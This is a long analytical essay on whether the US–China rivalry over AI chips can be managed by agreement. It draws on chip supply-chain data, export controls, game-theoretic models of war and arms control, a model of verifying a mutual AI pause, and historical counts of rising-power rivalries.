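# Can the rivalry over AI chips be managed by agreement? The evidence from past great-power competition

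## The rivalry over AI chips and the ways it might be managed

The United States and China compete over AI chips, the processors used to train and run artificial-intelligence models. The contest took its present form in October 2022, when the US government issued export controls (rules that ban the sale of a good to certain buyers or require a licence for it) to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China. China has put state money into its own chip industry and imposed its own export controls on minerals that chip makers need. Many analysts see the dispute as part of a great-power rivalry, a lasting contest between two leading states, each of which treats the other as its main threat.

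People disagree about whether the two governments can manage this contest by agreement, and they often argue from historical cases such as the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914, the Soviet–American arms treaties, and the Western embargoes of the Cold War. To judge how well these comparisons hold, a reader first needs to know what an AI chip is, who makes it, and what an agreement about chips could include.

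### What an AI chip does, and why the number of chips matters

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, and training or running it mostly means multiplying numbers in large batches. An AI chip does many of these multiplications at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, describes two core parts of the chip. The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the calculations. High-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory dies beside the logic die, holds the data and delivers it fast enough to keep the logic die running. Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two large logic dies and eight of these stacks in one package. Chips of this class cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

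A company or country's compute, the total computing capacity it can use, is roughly the number of its chips times the performance of each. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Washington think tank CSIS, says OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips and reports expert estimates that a single leading model could need millions by 2030. An Epoch analysis cited in IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to more chips, 33% to longer training and 27% to better chips. A developer short of chips can therefore make up only part of the shortfall by training for longer.

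Chips are also the input to AI that customs officers can stop. Anyone can copy software or send a dataset abroad in minutes, so CSET's *AI Chips*, an older paper from a Georgetown University research centre, judged hardware to be the natural target for control and software, data and algorithms to be poor ones.

The supply of chips limits AI development only loosely, though. Bradford, Li and Waxman report in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that the Chinese firm DeepSeek claimed to have matched ChatGPT with only about 2,000 of Nvidia's weaker chips. Harithas argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for one laboratory. He thought it could already match the American clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, but he expected that approach to fail once a single model needs millions. Later evidence tends to support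 that expectation. A November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Any proposal to limit AI chips has to start from uncertain estimates of how far behind China is, and these vary with what is counted. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of all AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts China's share by ownership at just over 5% at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 is the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about a third of all the compute in China, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

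### The supply chain and its choke points

Nvidia and Huawei design chips and rely on other companies for most of the manufacturing. A foundry prints the design onto silicon wafers with lithography machines, which project patterns of light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. The largest foundry for advanced chips is TSMC in Taiwan. Its Chinese counterpart, SMIC, cannot buy EUV machines, so it uses an older type and builds each fine pattern from several coarser exposures. This method is slow and expensive, and it fits fewer transistors on a chip. Epoch AI's figures are 113 million per square millimetre for SMIC's best process in mass production and roughly 224 million for the TSMC process used in Nvidia's newest chips. Another plant then mounts the logic dies and the memory side by side on a thin layer of wired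 silicon, a step called advanced packaging. Server makers install the finished chips, and data-centre operators link thousands of them together.

Most of the shares in the table come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's concentration. TSMC's share of fabrication comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes. Some of the data date from 2021, so the figures are approximate.

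| Step | Leading suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, about 86% of AI chips | Huawei, with its Ascend line |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | Home-made machines unlikely until after 2030 |
| Advanced logic fabrication | TSMC, about 90% | SMIC, without EUV |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | CXMT, at an early stage |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | Large capacity in ordinary assembly and testing |

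Nvidia's 86% probably describes sales on the open market. Google designs chips for its own use, and Epoch AI's ownership figures imply that those chips alone make up about a fifth of the world's AI compute.

A choke point is a production step controlled by so few firms or countries that they can cut others off. Economists measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. *Artificial Intelligence* scores memory at 4,174, packaging at 8,100 and EUV machines at roughly 10,000. But the step that holds up production changes from year to year. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the tightest step in late 2024 and early 2025, memory replaced it during 2025, and memory shortages are likely through 2027.

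Memory is Huawei's worst shortage too. Epoch expects the company to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, many of them with foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million much more powerful ones. Huawei's chips would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's that of 23 million, which puts Huawei's total at less than 4% of Nvidia's. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's total could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. These are model estimates with wide margins, but even the top of Epoch's range is only 6%.

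Most of the choke points Washington uses are in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. American rules apply there because they cover US-made chip equipment anywhere in the world. Bradford and colleagues point out that ASML gives Europe great leverage of its own. An agreement between the two main rivals would therefore depend on several other parties.

China controls choke points at the start of the supply chain, in raw materials. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It also mines roughly 70% of rare earths and processes 90%, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*. Beijing banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States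 in December 2024, in response to new chip controls, and added controls on rare earths in 2025. The Straits Times credits the mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down in that year's trade war. The 2024 ban is now suspended until 27 January 2027, but the general licence requirement and the prohibition on sales to the US military remain in force. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), the China specialist Bonnie Glaser calls the step a suspension and "not an elimination of China's export-control regime".

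Each side loses leverage as the other builds substitutes, and using a choke point gives the other side a reason to build them faster. Western countries can open mines and refineries at great cost, but China would have to reproduce the EUV machine, which looks harder.

### What each government says it fears

US officials said in 2022 that the controls were meant to deny China the chips used for its military modernisation and surveillance systems. Bradford and colleagues summarise the broader American aim as keeping a technological lead over a state that seeks to dominate its region. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 opens with President Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Harithas describes a more specific worry behind this aim, which is that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people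 at most mental work, will hold a lasting advantage over every other.

The Chinese government regards the controls as an attempt to contain its economic and military growth, and it is responding by pursuing self-sufficiency. It has some reason to fear being cut off. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. Beijing talks publicly about cooperation more than Washington does, and its July 2025 AI plan called for a global system of governance through the United Nations. The Australian Institute of International Affairs essay attributes this language to a mixture of conviction and diplomacy.

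The military case for the controls rests on what AI might do for an army, since weapons now in service do not need the best chips. An American stealth fighter, for example, still flies with chips of a type about twenty years old, far behind those in a new phone. AI chips have both civilian and military uses, and an outsider cannot tell from the chip which use the buyer intends. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay against the controls, argues that the Chinese firms with the most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to the armed forces. Even if that is right today, it does not address an American planner's worry about what those firms could be told to do later.

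### Four kinds of arrangement

A cooperative arrangement is any agreed restraint, exchange or communication channel between rivals, from an informal understanding to a treaty with inspections. There are at least four kinds, and evidence that one is possible does little to show whether the others are.

The least demanding way to manage the rivalry is a channel for crises, such as a telephone line, a named official, or a habit of giving notice. Trump and Xi Jinping took a step in this direction in 2026, when they agreed at their meetings to improve communication on AI-related risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A channel would succeed if, after an accident or an attack of unclear origin, someone answered, the other side believed the answer, and neither government retaliated by mistake. This would not require either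 country to limit the chips it buys or builds.

Terms of trade settle who may sell what to whom. In July 2025 the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again, as part of a deal in which China eased its curbs on rare earths. Such a deal succeeds if the goods move and firms can rely on the terms for long enough to plan a factory around them. Under the current trade truce, agreed in South Korea in autumn 2025, the two countries have suspended some tariffs and export curbs. The truce gives firms little time to plan, because China's latest extension of its suspension of minerals curbs lasts only two months.

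Mutual limits go further: both countries would accept a ceiling on the chips they make or own, or on what they do with them, such as the size of a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce such a deal, describes a design in which inspectors track every new AI chip from the foundry to a controlled data centre, the parties refuse transfers outside the scheme by default, and production stops at any plant that inspectors cannot track. The design relies on there being few such plants, one of the choke points described above. A limit succeeds if both sides stay under it, each can see that the other does, and a breakout (a secret or sudden move past the limit) would be detected in time to respond. One danger, singled out in the notes to the draft treaty, is that a country could join, build up a chip industry under the treaty's protection, and then withdraw with its factories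 intact. Export controls are not limits in this sense, since one side imposes them on the other. This is true even of the US rule of November 2026 on Chinese firms that rent compute abroad, although that rule does restrict use (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

Under joint control, the two governments would own or run some chips, plants or data centres together, so that neither could use them without the other's consent. The arrangement would succeed if no separate national programme could rival the joint one. It is hard to picture in practice because the buildings would have to stand on some country's territory, and that country could seize them.

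### Three questions that people run together

Managing the chip rivalry could mean avoiding war between the United States and China, slowing the race, or keeping trade going. Countries can achieve one of these without the others. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, yet they built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and traded little. Since the truce of 2025, the United States and China have kept some trade going, but the race shows no sign of slowing. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

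Progress on one question can also set back another. Selling better chips to China helps trade but speeds up China's AI development. Withholding them slows China down but, if The Cairo Review essay is right, makes war more likely. The essay argues that leaders will come to believe the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive advantage, while neither side can tell how close the other is. If Beijing thought that American firms were nearly there, using chips from TSMC's plants in Taiwan, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not. This is conjecture about how leaders would reason, and the essay says that officials in Beijing probably have not thought the matter through. China's greater exposure to a break in chip supply also gives it a reason to avoid war over Taiwan, which would cut off chips its own economy needs. Still, the argument shows that a policy can help the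 United States in the AI race and also raise the risk of war.

### What past cases can show

History is weak evidence on all three questions. The best-known list of rising powers that challenged ruling ones, by the political scientist Graham Allison, has only sixteen cases in five centuries. If sixteen rivalries were independent draws from a single process and eight ended in war, the result would still be compatible with an underlying rate of war anywhere between about 25% and 75%. Real cases are even weaker evidence, because the people who choose them know how they ended, and a rivalry that two governments defused early may never have been recognised as one. The cases also differ from one another and from the present. A battleship took years to build and foreign observers could count it in harbour, whereas private firms make AI chips by the million and sell them mostly to other private firms.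 Still, a single counterexample can refute the claim that rivals never agree, or that they always fight. A detailed history can establish what a government knew when it signed or refused an agreement, and so whether the supposed cause of the agreement was present. If agreements that lasted under very different circumstances shared some condition, such as each side's ability to count the other's weapons, there is good reason to ask whether AI chips meet it.

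## Theory: why rivals race and when they can agree

Because there are so few past cases, researchers need theory to decide which conditions to look for in them. Political scientists and economists have modeled what two rival governments would do if each acted sensibly on what it knew, and several of these models are relevant to AI chips. They don't all support the same policy, since slowing a rival's growth prevents war in one model and provokes it in another.

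### The security dilemma

States face a security dilemma because most of the measures one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet that could keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid foreign coasts and cut off foreign trade. No authority above the states could hold Britain to a promise not to use it that way, and even a foreign government that trusted the current British cabinet had to consider what the next one might do.

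AI chips create the same dilemma. Making chips at home protects China against an embargo, but also gives its army compute that Washington cannot cut off. An American data centre that serves paying customers could switch to military work. Jervis argues that the dilemma is milder where defence is easier than attack and where defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. AI chips fail the second condition, and whether AI will favour attack or defence is an open question.

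The strongest driver of the dilemma is the fear of holding back while the other side does not. A state that could survive a rival's cheating can wait and see. When Americans argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to withstand a Soviet lead, while its supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly be catastrophic. People arguing about chips divide in much the same way. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has roughly seven times as much AI compute as China, so it could tolerate some cheating unless a few months' lead in AGI would be decisive. China has no such margin. Jervis also warns that a state can be so secure that it frightens others, because it could exploit them and lose little if relations broke down.

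### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Game theorists use two standard tables to describe the choice between restraint and build-up. In each cell below, the first number is the American government's ranking of that outcome and the second is the Chinese government's, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | China holds back | China builds up |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
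| **US builds up** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

**Stag hunt**

| | China holds back | China builds up |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **US builds up** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States does better by building up whatever China does. If China holds back, building up gets the United States its first choice instead of its second, and if China builds up, its third instead of its fourth. China reasons the same way, so both build up and get their third choice, although both would have preferred mutual restraint. The stag hunt comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. In the stag hunt, mutual restraint is each government's first choice, and a government builds up only because it fears that the other will.

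The two games require different agreements. In a stag hunt, it may be enough for each side to show the other that it is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government that is sure of the other's restraint has even more to gain by cheating, so the agreement has to make cheating unprofitable. Repetition helps because each side can respond to cheating in later rounds. It helps much less if one successful round of cheating could decide the contest, as many people believe is the case with AGI.

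Officials sometimes rank outcomes like this. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The writer considered a British line alone, a Russian line alone, and both lines, and favoured building, but he left out the case in which neither country built.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that global competition over AI is closer to a stag hunt than a race. They describe a race as a contest for something that only one side can enjoy, but one country's use of an AI model takes little from another's. Anyone can download and run DeepSeek's models. The "stag" is partly commercial gain and partly avoiding mistakes, such as escalation when one side overestimates the threat from the other. They doubt that selling chips to China leaves the United States worse off,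 because foreign dependence on American technology gives Washington leverage.

This shows that both countries would gain from cooperating, but that is true in both tables. The games differ in whether a government would rather hold back together with its rival or get ahead alone. The fact that two countries can run the same model does not settle this, because they cannot both have the stronger army. Chips are also scarcer than models. While memory is in short supply, a processor that goes to a Chinese firm is one that an American firm does not get. President Trump's talk of unchallenged dominance seems to match the ranking in the first table, though leaders also say such things to bargain or to please voters.

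### Why rivals fight when a deal would be cheaper

The security dilemma explains why states fear each other and arm but, as Fearon (1995) pointed out in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, it does not explain why they fight. Suppose one state would win a war with probability 0.7, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of what is in dispute by fighting. The stronger state can then expect a net 0.6 of what is in dispute from a war, and the weaker one 0.2. Any settlement that gives the stronger state between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves both better off than fighting. A good explanation of war must therefore include what stops states from reaching such a settlement.

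Fearon thinks there are two convincing answers. One is that governments know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals do not, and have reasons to mislead them. This is a common problem with chips. Epoch AI can estimate smuggling into China only within a wide range, and nobody holding smuggled chips has a reason to help narrow it, because a firm that admits to owning them invites enforcement. Governments also have a reason to hide a chip shortage, since admitting to one invites pressure.

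Better information does not always bring peace, however. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. British leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted and made a series of concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they concluded that nothing they could accept would satisfy him, and they became more willing to fight.

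Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides now, but one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it after growing stronger. Powell argues that this problem also covers disputes over things that cannot be divided, and a decisive lead in AI may be one of them. In principle, two states could avoid war by drawing lots for such a prize, with each state's odds equal to its chance of winning a war, but the loser could still fight.

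### A worked example of shifting power

A simplified version of Powell's model illustrates the commitment problem with numbers. A leading state faces a rising one, and 10% of the value at stake between them comes now and 90% later. The leader has a 70% chance of winning a war now but only a 40% chance later. In a war at either date, each side suffers losses equal to 10% of what is then at stake, and the winner takes the rest for good.

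If the leader fights now, it can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.60.

To avoid that war, the rising state can give the leader all of today's benefits, worth 0.10. It can also promise a share of the remaining 0.90, but once it is stronger, it could expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 of that value from a war and will not settle for less. The leader can therefore count on at most half of the 0.90, which is 0.45. The most it can count on from peace is 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55, less than it expects from war now, so it fights.

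If an agreement instead slows the shift and holds the leader's later chance of winning at 0.5, the rising state could expect only 0.4 of the future from a war. The leader could then keep up to 0.6 of the future, which is worth 0.54. Adding today's 0.10 brings the leader's total from peace to as much as 0.64, so peace becomes the better choice.

| | War now | Peace, no agreement | Peace under the agreement |
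|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's later chance of winning | – | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Leader's share of today's benefits | – | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Most it can count on later | – | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| **Leader's total** | **0.60** | **0.55** | **0.64** |
| **Rising state's total** | **0.20** | **0.45** | **0.36** |

Both states would do better with a settlement of 0.65 for the leader and 0.35 for the rising state than with the war in the first column. But the rising state would have to accept 0.35 at a time when it could expect 0.45 from a war, and the leader knows this. Both governments reason clearly and know all the numbers, and neither wants war for its own sake.

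The agreement does not have to stop the rising state's growth. In this example, the leader prefers peace as long as its later chance of winning stays above about 0.46. Powell gives the general rule that bargaining breaks down when the share the rising state can secure for itself grows from one period to the next by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. Here the saving is 0.20, and the rising state's share grows by 0.25 without the agreement but only 0.16 with it.

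The same logic applies to measures short of war. Powell (2004) finds it in coups, secessionist civil wars and politicians' efforts to put a policy beyond their successors' reach. In each case, someone uses power wastefully now to lock in a share that they expect to lose. A ban on chip sales fits this description. It costs American firms revenue and invites retaliation over minerals, but it protects a lead that Washington fears losing. Because a state loses much less by imposing an embargo than by fighting a war, a shift in power far too small to start a war may still lead to an embargo. An embargo also secures much less than a military victory would, since the target keeps building substitutes. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of a pre-emptive attack before one state builds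 superintelligence.

Chips complicate the bargaining because they are a source of power as well as a thing to trade. Each sale to China today could make China a stronger negotiator next year. In a later model of Fearon's, which Powell extends, two sides can still go on making small deals without fighting if each concession moves the balance of power only a little. Talks are certain to fail only where one more concession would produce a large jump. If war would destroy a fifth of the value at stake, and both sides care nearly as much about the future as the present, that jump has to be at least 25 percentage points in the chance of winning. A steady trade in chips of middling quality could keep each shift smaller than that. This would be much harder if both governments believed in a threshold, such as AGI, beyond which the leader wins everything.

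The agreement in the worked example must also be credible. Once the leader has given up its chance to strike, the rising state gains by breaking the limit, because it gets 0.45 instead of 0.36. Its promise to grow slowly is therefore no more credible than a promise to share, unless the leader can see a breach and respond before the balance of power has moved.

### When a state expects to lose its trade

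In these models the declining state starts the war, and the rising one has reason to wait. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that Germany and Japan do not fit this pattern, because both were weak but rising before the Second World War and still attacked.

Liberals have long argued that trade makes war too expensive, and realists that dependence on foreigners makes a state feel vulnerable and so more aggressive. The political scientist Dale Copeland's trade-expectations theory holds that either can be true, depending on what the dependent state expects. A state that expects foreign goods to keep coming has a great deal to lose from a war. One that relies on them just as heavily but believes its suppliers are about to cut it off can foresee its own decline, and has a reason to act while it is still strong. The theory applies well to Japan after the American oil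 embargo of 1941, Copeland's best-known case. Jervis had made part of the same point when he traced Japan's drive into China and South-East Asia partly to its need for supplies that would still flow in wartime.

Copeland's and Powell's theories are compatible, and together they point to a problem for Washington. In the worked example, anything that slows the rising state makes the leader less inclined to attack. But if the leader slows it with a successful embargo, the target becomes the state that expects to decline. The target must then choose, as the leader did before, between acting now and accepting less later. To reassure China, the United States would have to promise that the controls will not tighten further, but no administration can bind the next one. China's dependence on foreign chips and memory could therefore restrain it or provoke it, depending on what Beijing expects of future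 supply. A truce that the two governments renew a few months at a time does little to improve those expectations.

The theory's weak point is that expectations are hard to observe. A historian who knows that Japan attacked will find plenty of evidence that its leaders expected the worst. A state that fears losing its supplies also has options other than war, and China has so far responded to the chip controls with subsidies, stockpiles and its own curbs on minerals.

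### Why inspection is hard to agree on

Rivals rarely agree to limit arms, even though credible limits could prevent both wars and wasteful build-ups. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offered a reason in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). They argue that a state will accept a limit only if it can check that its rival is complying, but the inspection that proves compliance also exposes the inspected state's weaknesses, which the other side could exploit in a war or a renewed arms race. An inspector who counts missiles, for example, also learns where they are. Inspection therefore has to reveal enough to prove compliance without putting the inspected state in danger. For some weapons this is impossible, so the two sides reach no agreement even if both governments would gladly accept the limit itself. Lamberth and Scharre draw on this argument in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*.

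An inspector counting the chips in a data centre would learn where the building is and how it gets its power, and might learn something about the models inside. How much the inspector learns depends on the method of inspection. The American and Chinese governments would probably worry that inspections would expose their leading laboratories to spying and give the other side a list of targets.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the argument in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) to explain why some technologies are easier to limit than others. They look at how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. When the military version looks different from the civilian one, inspectors can check it from a distance and learn little else. When the two look the same, inspectors need closer access to find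 a violation, and if the technology is also widespread, that access reveals much that has nothing to do with the agreement. Cooperation is least likely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widespread.

AI chips are close to that worst case because they have both military and civilian uses and most of their buyers are private. Limiting the total number of chips, regardless of use, would avoid part of the problem because inspectors would not need to judge anyone's intentions. But the limit would also apply to civilian business, which makes it much more expensive to accept than a ceiling on missiles.

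Lamberth and Scharre think a ban on all military AI is unworkable but narrower limits might hold, and they list restrictions on computing hardware as one possible way to verify them. They also observe that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. That counts against a chip agreement in particular, because the governments that most fear losing the AI race are the ones that think winning it is most valuable.

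### A model of a mutual pause

The arguments so far imply that an agreement needs inspection that can reveal cheating in time and whose burdens both sides will accept. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies both conditions in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) to test proposals such as Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause. Gan models a leader and a follower that both stop improving their AI systems for 36 months while continuing safety research. Either could secretly start again.

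The calculation starts with how long the follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. The follower is six months behind, and about 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. As it gets closer, it has less left to copy and has to rely on its own slower research, so it would need 12 months to catch up rather than six.

The time a cheating follower would need to catch up shrinks as the pause goes on. The model assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months whether or not anyone is training better AI systems, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips. A follower that cheats after 12 months of pause would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that cheats after 24 months would catch up in 5.7. Until then, the gap between the two countries' AI systems stays exactly as it was on the first day, so there is no visible change. This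 differs from Powell's problem, in which the balance of power shifts.

Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a successful secret advance, 1.0 for an open race, and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If inspectors discover a secret advance in time, the other side restarts its own programme and the cheating country gets only 1.0, as in an open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery in time reaches 32%. Inspectors would still fail to catch about two cheats in three in time, so "deterrence" here means only that a country gains nothing on average by cheating.

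A 32% chance of detecting the cheating is easy to reach in 12 months and harder in six. Less time requires more intensive monitoring, which costs more. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. On Gan's figures, the cost of adequate monitoring reaches 1.5 when the response window, the time available to discover and answer a secret advance, is 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, adequate monitoring is still possible, but it costs more than the agreement is worth.

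| Cost of monitoring | Response window the agreement needs | Last month at which both would cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 3.45 months | 31.8 |
| Baseline | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| Double the baseline | 13.79 months | Never |

The model stops applying at month 31.8, the figure in the first row, because by then the pause would end before a cheat could catch up. In the last row, the agreement needs a longer window than the 12 months available at the start. If the leader takes two months to restart its programme after a discovery, the baseline date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

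These dates rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Gan chose illustrative values for the payoffs and monitoring costs, and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The model also sets the leader's chance to cheat by assumption, with a constant 12-month window for discovering any cheating. It treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, although in the same simulation a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still reach the most advanced AI first. The model does establish the direction of the effects. If compute keeps growing and the payoffs and monitoring costs stay the same, a pause becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts.

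The main case also assumes a follower with very little compute of its own. Its independent research runs at 0.13 of the leader's speed, which corresponds to 1.7% of the leader's compute. China has about a seventh of the American total, by Epoch AI's count. In the model, four times the compute doubles the speed, so if both countries gave the same share to research, China would run at about 0.37 of the American speed. Gan's nearest cases are 0.27, where cooperation lasts to month 8.0, and 0.42, where it lasts to month 2.5. The comparison is crude, because national totals do not show how much compute one laboratory can gather, but it suggests that 18.9 months is optimistic for the present rivalry and that a narrower gap in chips would leave even less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the baseline cost the two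 could never agree.

The model also omits the harm that transparency can do to a government's security, which bears directly on Coe and Vaynman's argument. It counts only the expense of monitoring. With the other inputs unchanged, no agreement can begin if monitoring costs about 74% more than the baseline. An agreement would therefore be impossible from the start if the secrets a government exposed to inspectors were worth three-quarters of what it spent on the inspections.

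The model also helps explain the dispute over which game the two countries are playing. Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma, partly by setting the risk of catastrophe at 20% if one country advances alone, compared with 10% if both pause and 40% if both race. If the 20% were raised above 34% and nothing else changed, mutual restraint would become each country's first choice. The game would then be the stag hunt that Babic and Wong describe, although they reach it by a different argument. A government will see a prisoner's dilemma if it thinks it could safely build very advanced AI by itself, and a stag hunt if it thinks it would probably lose control of the result. The dispute is therefore partly about AI safety, which neither trade policy nor diplomatic history can settle.

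More danger does not always make agreement easier. Gan also runs the model with the much higher risks of the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which an open race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At that level of risk, the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart the race, so its threat to respond is not credible and monitoring does not deter cheating. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and the cost of monitoring ends cooperation by month 10.4.

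The most useful result for an agreement about chips concerns the growth of compute. Compute growth and the cost of monitoring move the dates more than the other inputs Gan varied. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation ends at month 10.9. Compute growth is also the only reason the follower's catch-up time shrinks. A pause that stopped both countries from adding AI chips, as well as from training better models, would keep the response window at 12 months or more for as long as the pause held. Inspectors would then have to find hidden chips and chip plants as well as hidden training runs.

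## Counts of past rivalries, arms races and arms agreements

The models above explain how a shift in power or an arms build-up could lead to war, but not how often it does. To find out, researchers have listed past rivalries, arms races and arms agreements and counted the outcomes. None of these lists includes a contest over a component that private companies sell to one another, so each count applies only indirectly to AI chips.

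### Sixteen rising powers

Politicians and journalists usually quote Graham Allison's count. Allison led a project at Harvard's Belfer Center that looked for every case since about 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. The center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen cases, twelve of which ended in war. The name refers to the Greek historian Thucydides, who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta.

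According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the team drew its cases from broad works by historians such as Paul Kennedy and A. J. P. Taylor, noting each contest they described between a rising and a ruling power, and then compared their views with specialist accounts. It used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements. The team counted a conflict as a war only if it killed at least 1,000 people a year. It set no such threshold for "rise" or "rule", and it concedes that there is no agreed measure of national power.

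Four of the sixteen contests ended without war.

| Ruling power | Rising power | Period | What helped to keep the peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | Spain | Late 15th century | A treaty dividing overseas claims |
| Britain | United States | Around 1900 | British concessions in the Americas |
| United States | Soviet Union | Cold War | Nuclear weapons |
| Britain and France | Germany | Since the 1990s | Membership of the same alliances |

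Only Spain and Portugal settled their contest by agreeing to share what both wanted. The Treaty of Tordesillas of 1494 drew a line through the Atlantic and gave each crown one side. Neither could afford another war, and the pope, who had arbitrated, could excommunicate a king who defied him. No outside authority has comparable power over Washington and Beijing. The project records only whether rivals fought, not whether they agreed on any limits, so the four peaceful cases in sixteen do not show how often agreements succeed.

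In the case closest to a trade dispute, England's Navigation Act of 1651 shut Dutch ships out of much of the country's trade, and war followed the next year. The Case File quotes the political scientist Jack Levy's warning that a purely economic explanation of these wars is misleading, because the commercial rivalry had become a strategic one. That also fairly describes the chip dispute, but England was a rising power taking trade from the leader, whereas the United States is the leader and is trying to stay ahead.

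### How much the sixteen cases can tell us

War broke out in 75% of the sixteen cases. If these were a random sample of all such rivalries, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 90%. This is a 95% interval calculated with the Wilson method, a standard way to put a margin of error on a proportion.

Even the lower figure depends on how the team divided up the Second World War. It counted Germany's war against Britain, France and the Soviet Union separately from Japan's war against the United States. If they count as one case, there were eleven wars in fifteen cases and the interval starts at 48%. Other cases are related too; the Hapsburgs, for instance, appear in three in a row, against France, the Ottomans and Sweden.

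The sixteen cases are not a random sample. The Belfer Center says it sought every case, but that removes the problem of selection only if other people using the same definition would find the same cases. Graduate students and faculty at NYU used the same question, method and literature and found 21. They then dropped three they thought were mainly about religion or dynastic succession, which left 18.

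Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, objects that the list selects for hostility. The team looked for states that threatened each other and then counted how many fought. Hanania compares this to watching the most aggressive people in a bar to predict whether any two strong strangers will fight.

The list also covers five centuries, and Hanania thinks the most important factor it omits is time. The project's website names 14 more cases under review, seven of which ended in war. Adding them would give 19 wars in 30 cases, or 63%. Only one of the seven cases since the mid-twentieth century led to war. Many scholars credit nuclear weapons with this change, though Hanania points out that wealth, mass media and satellite imagery also changed over the same period. One in seven is no better a basis for prediction than 12 in 16, since its Wilson interval runs from about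 3% to 51%.

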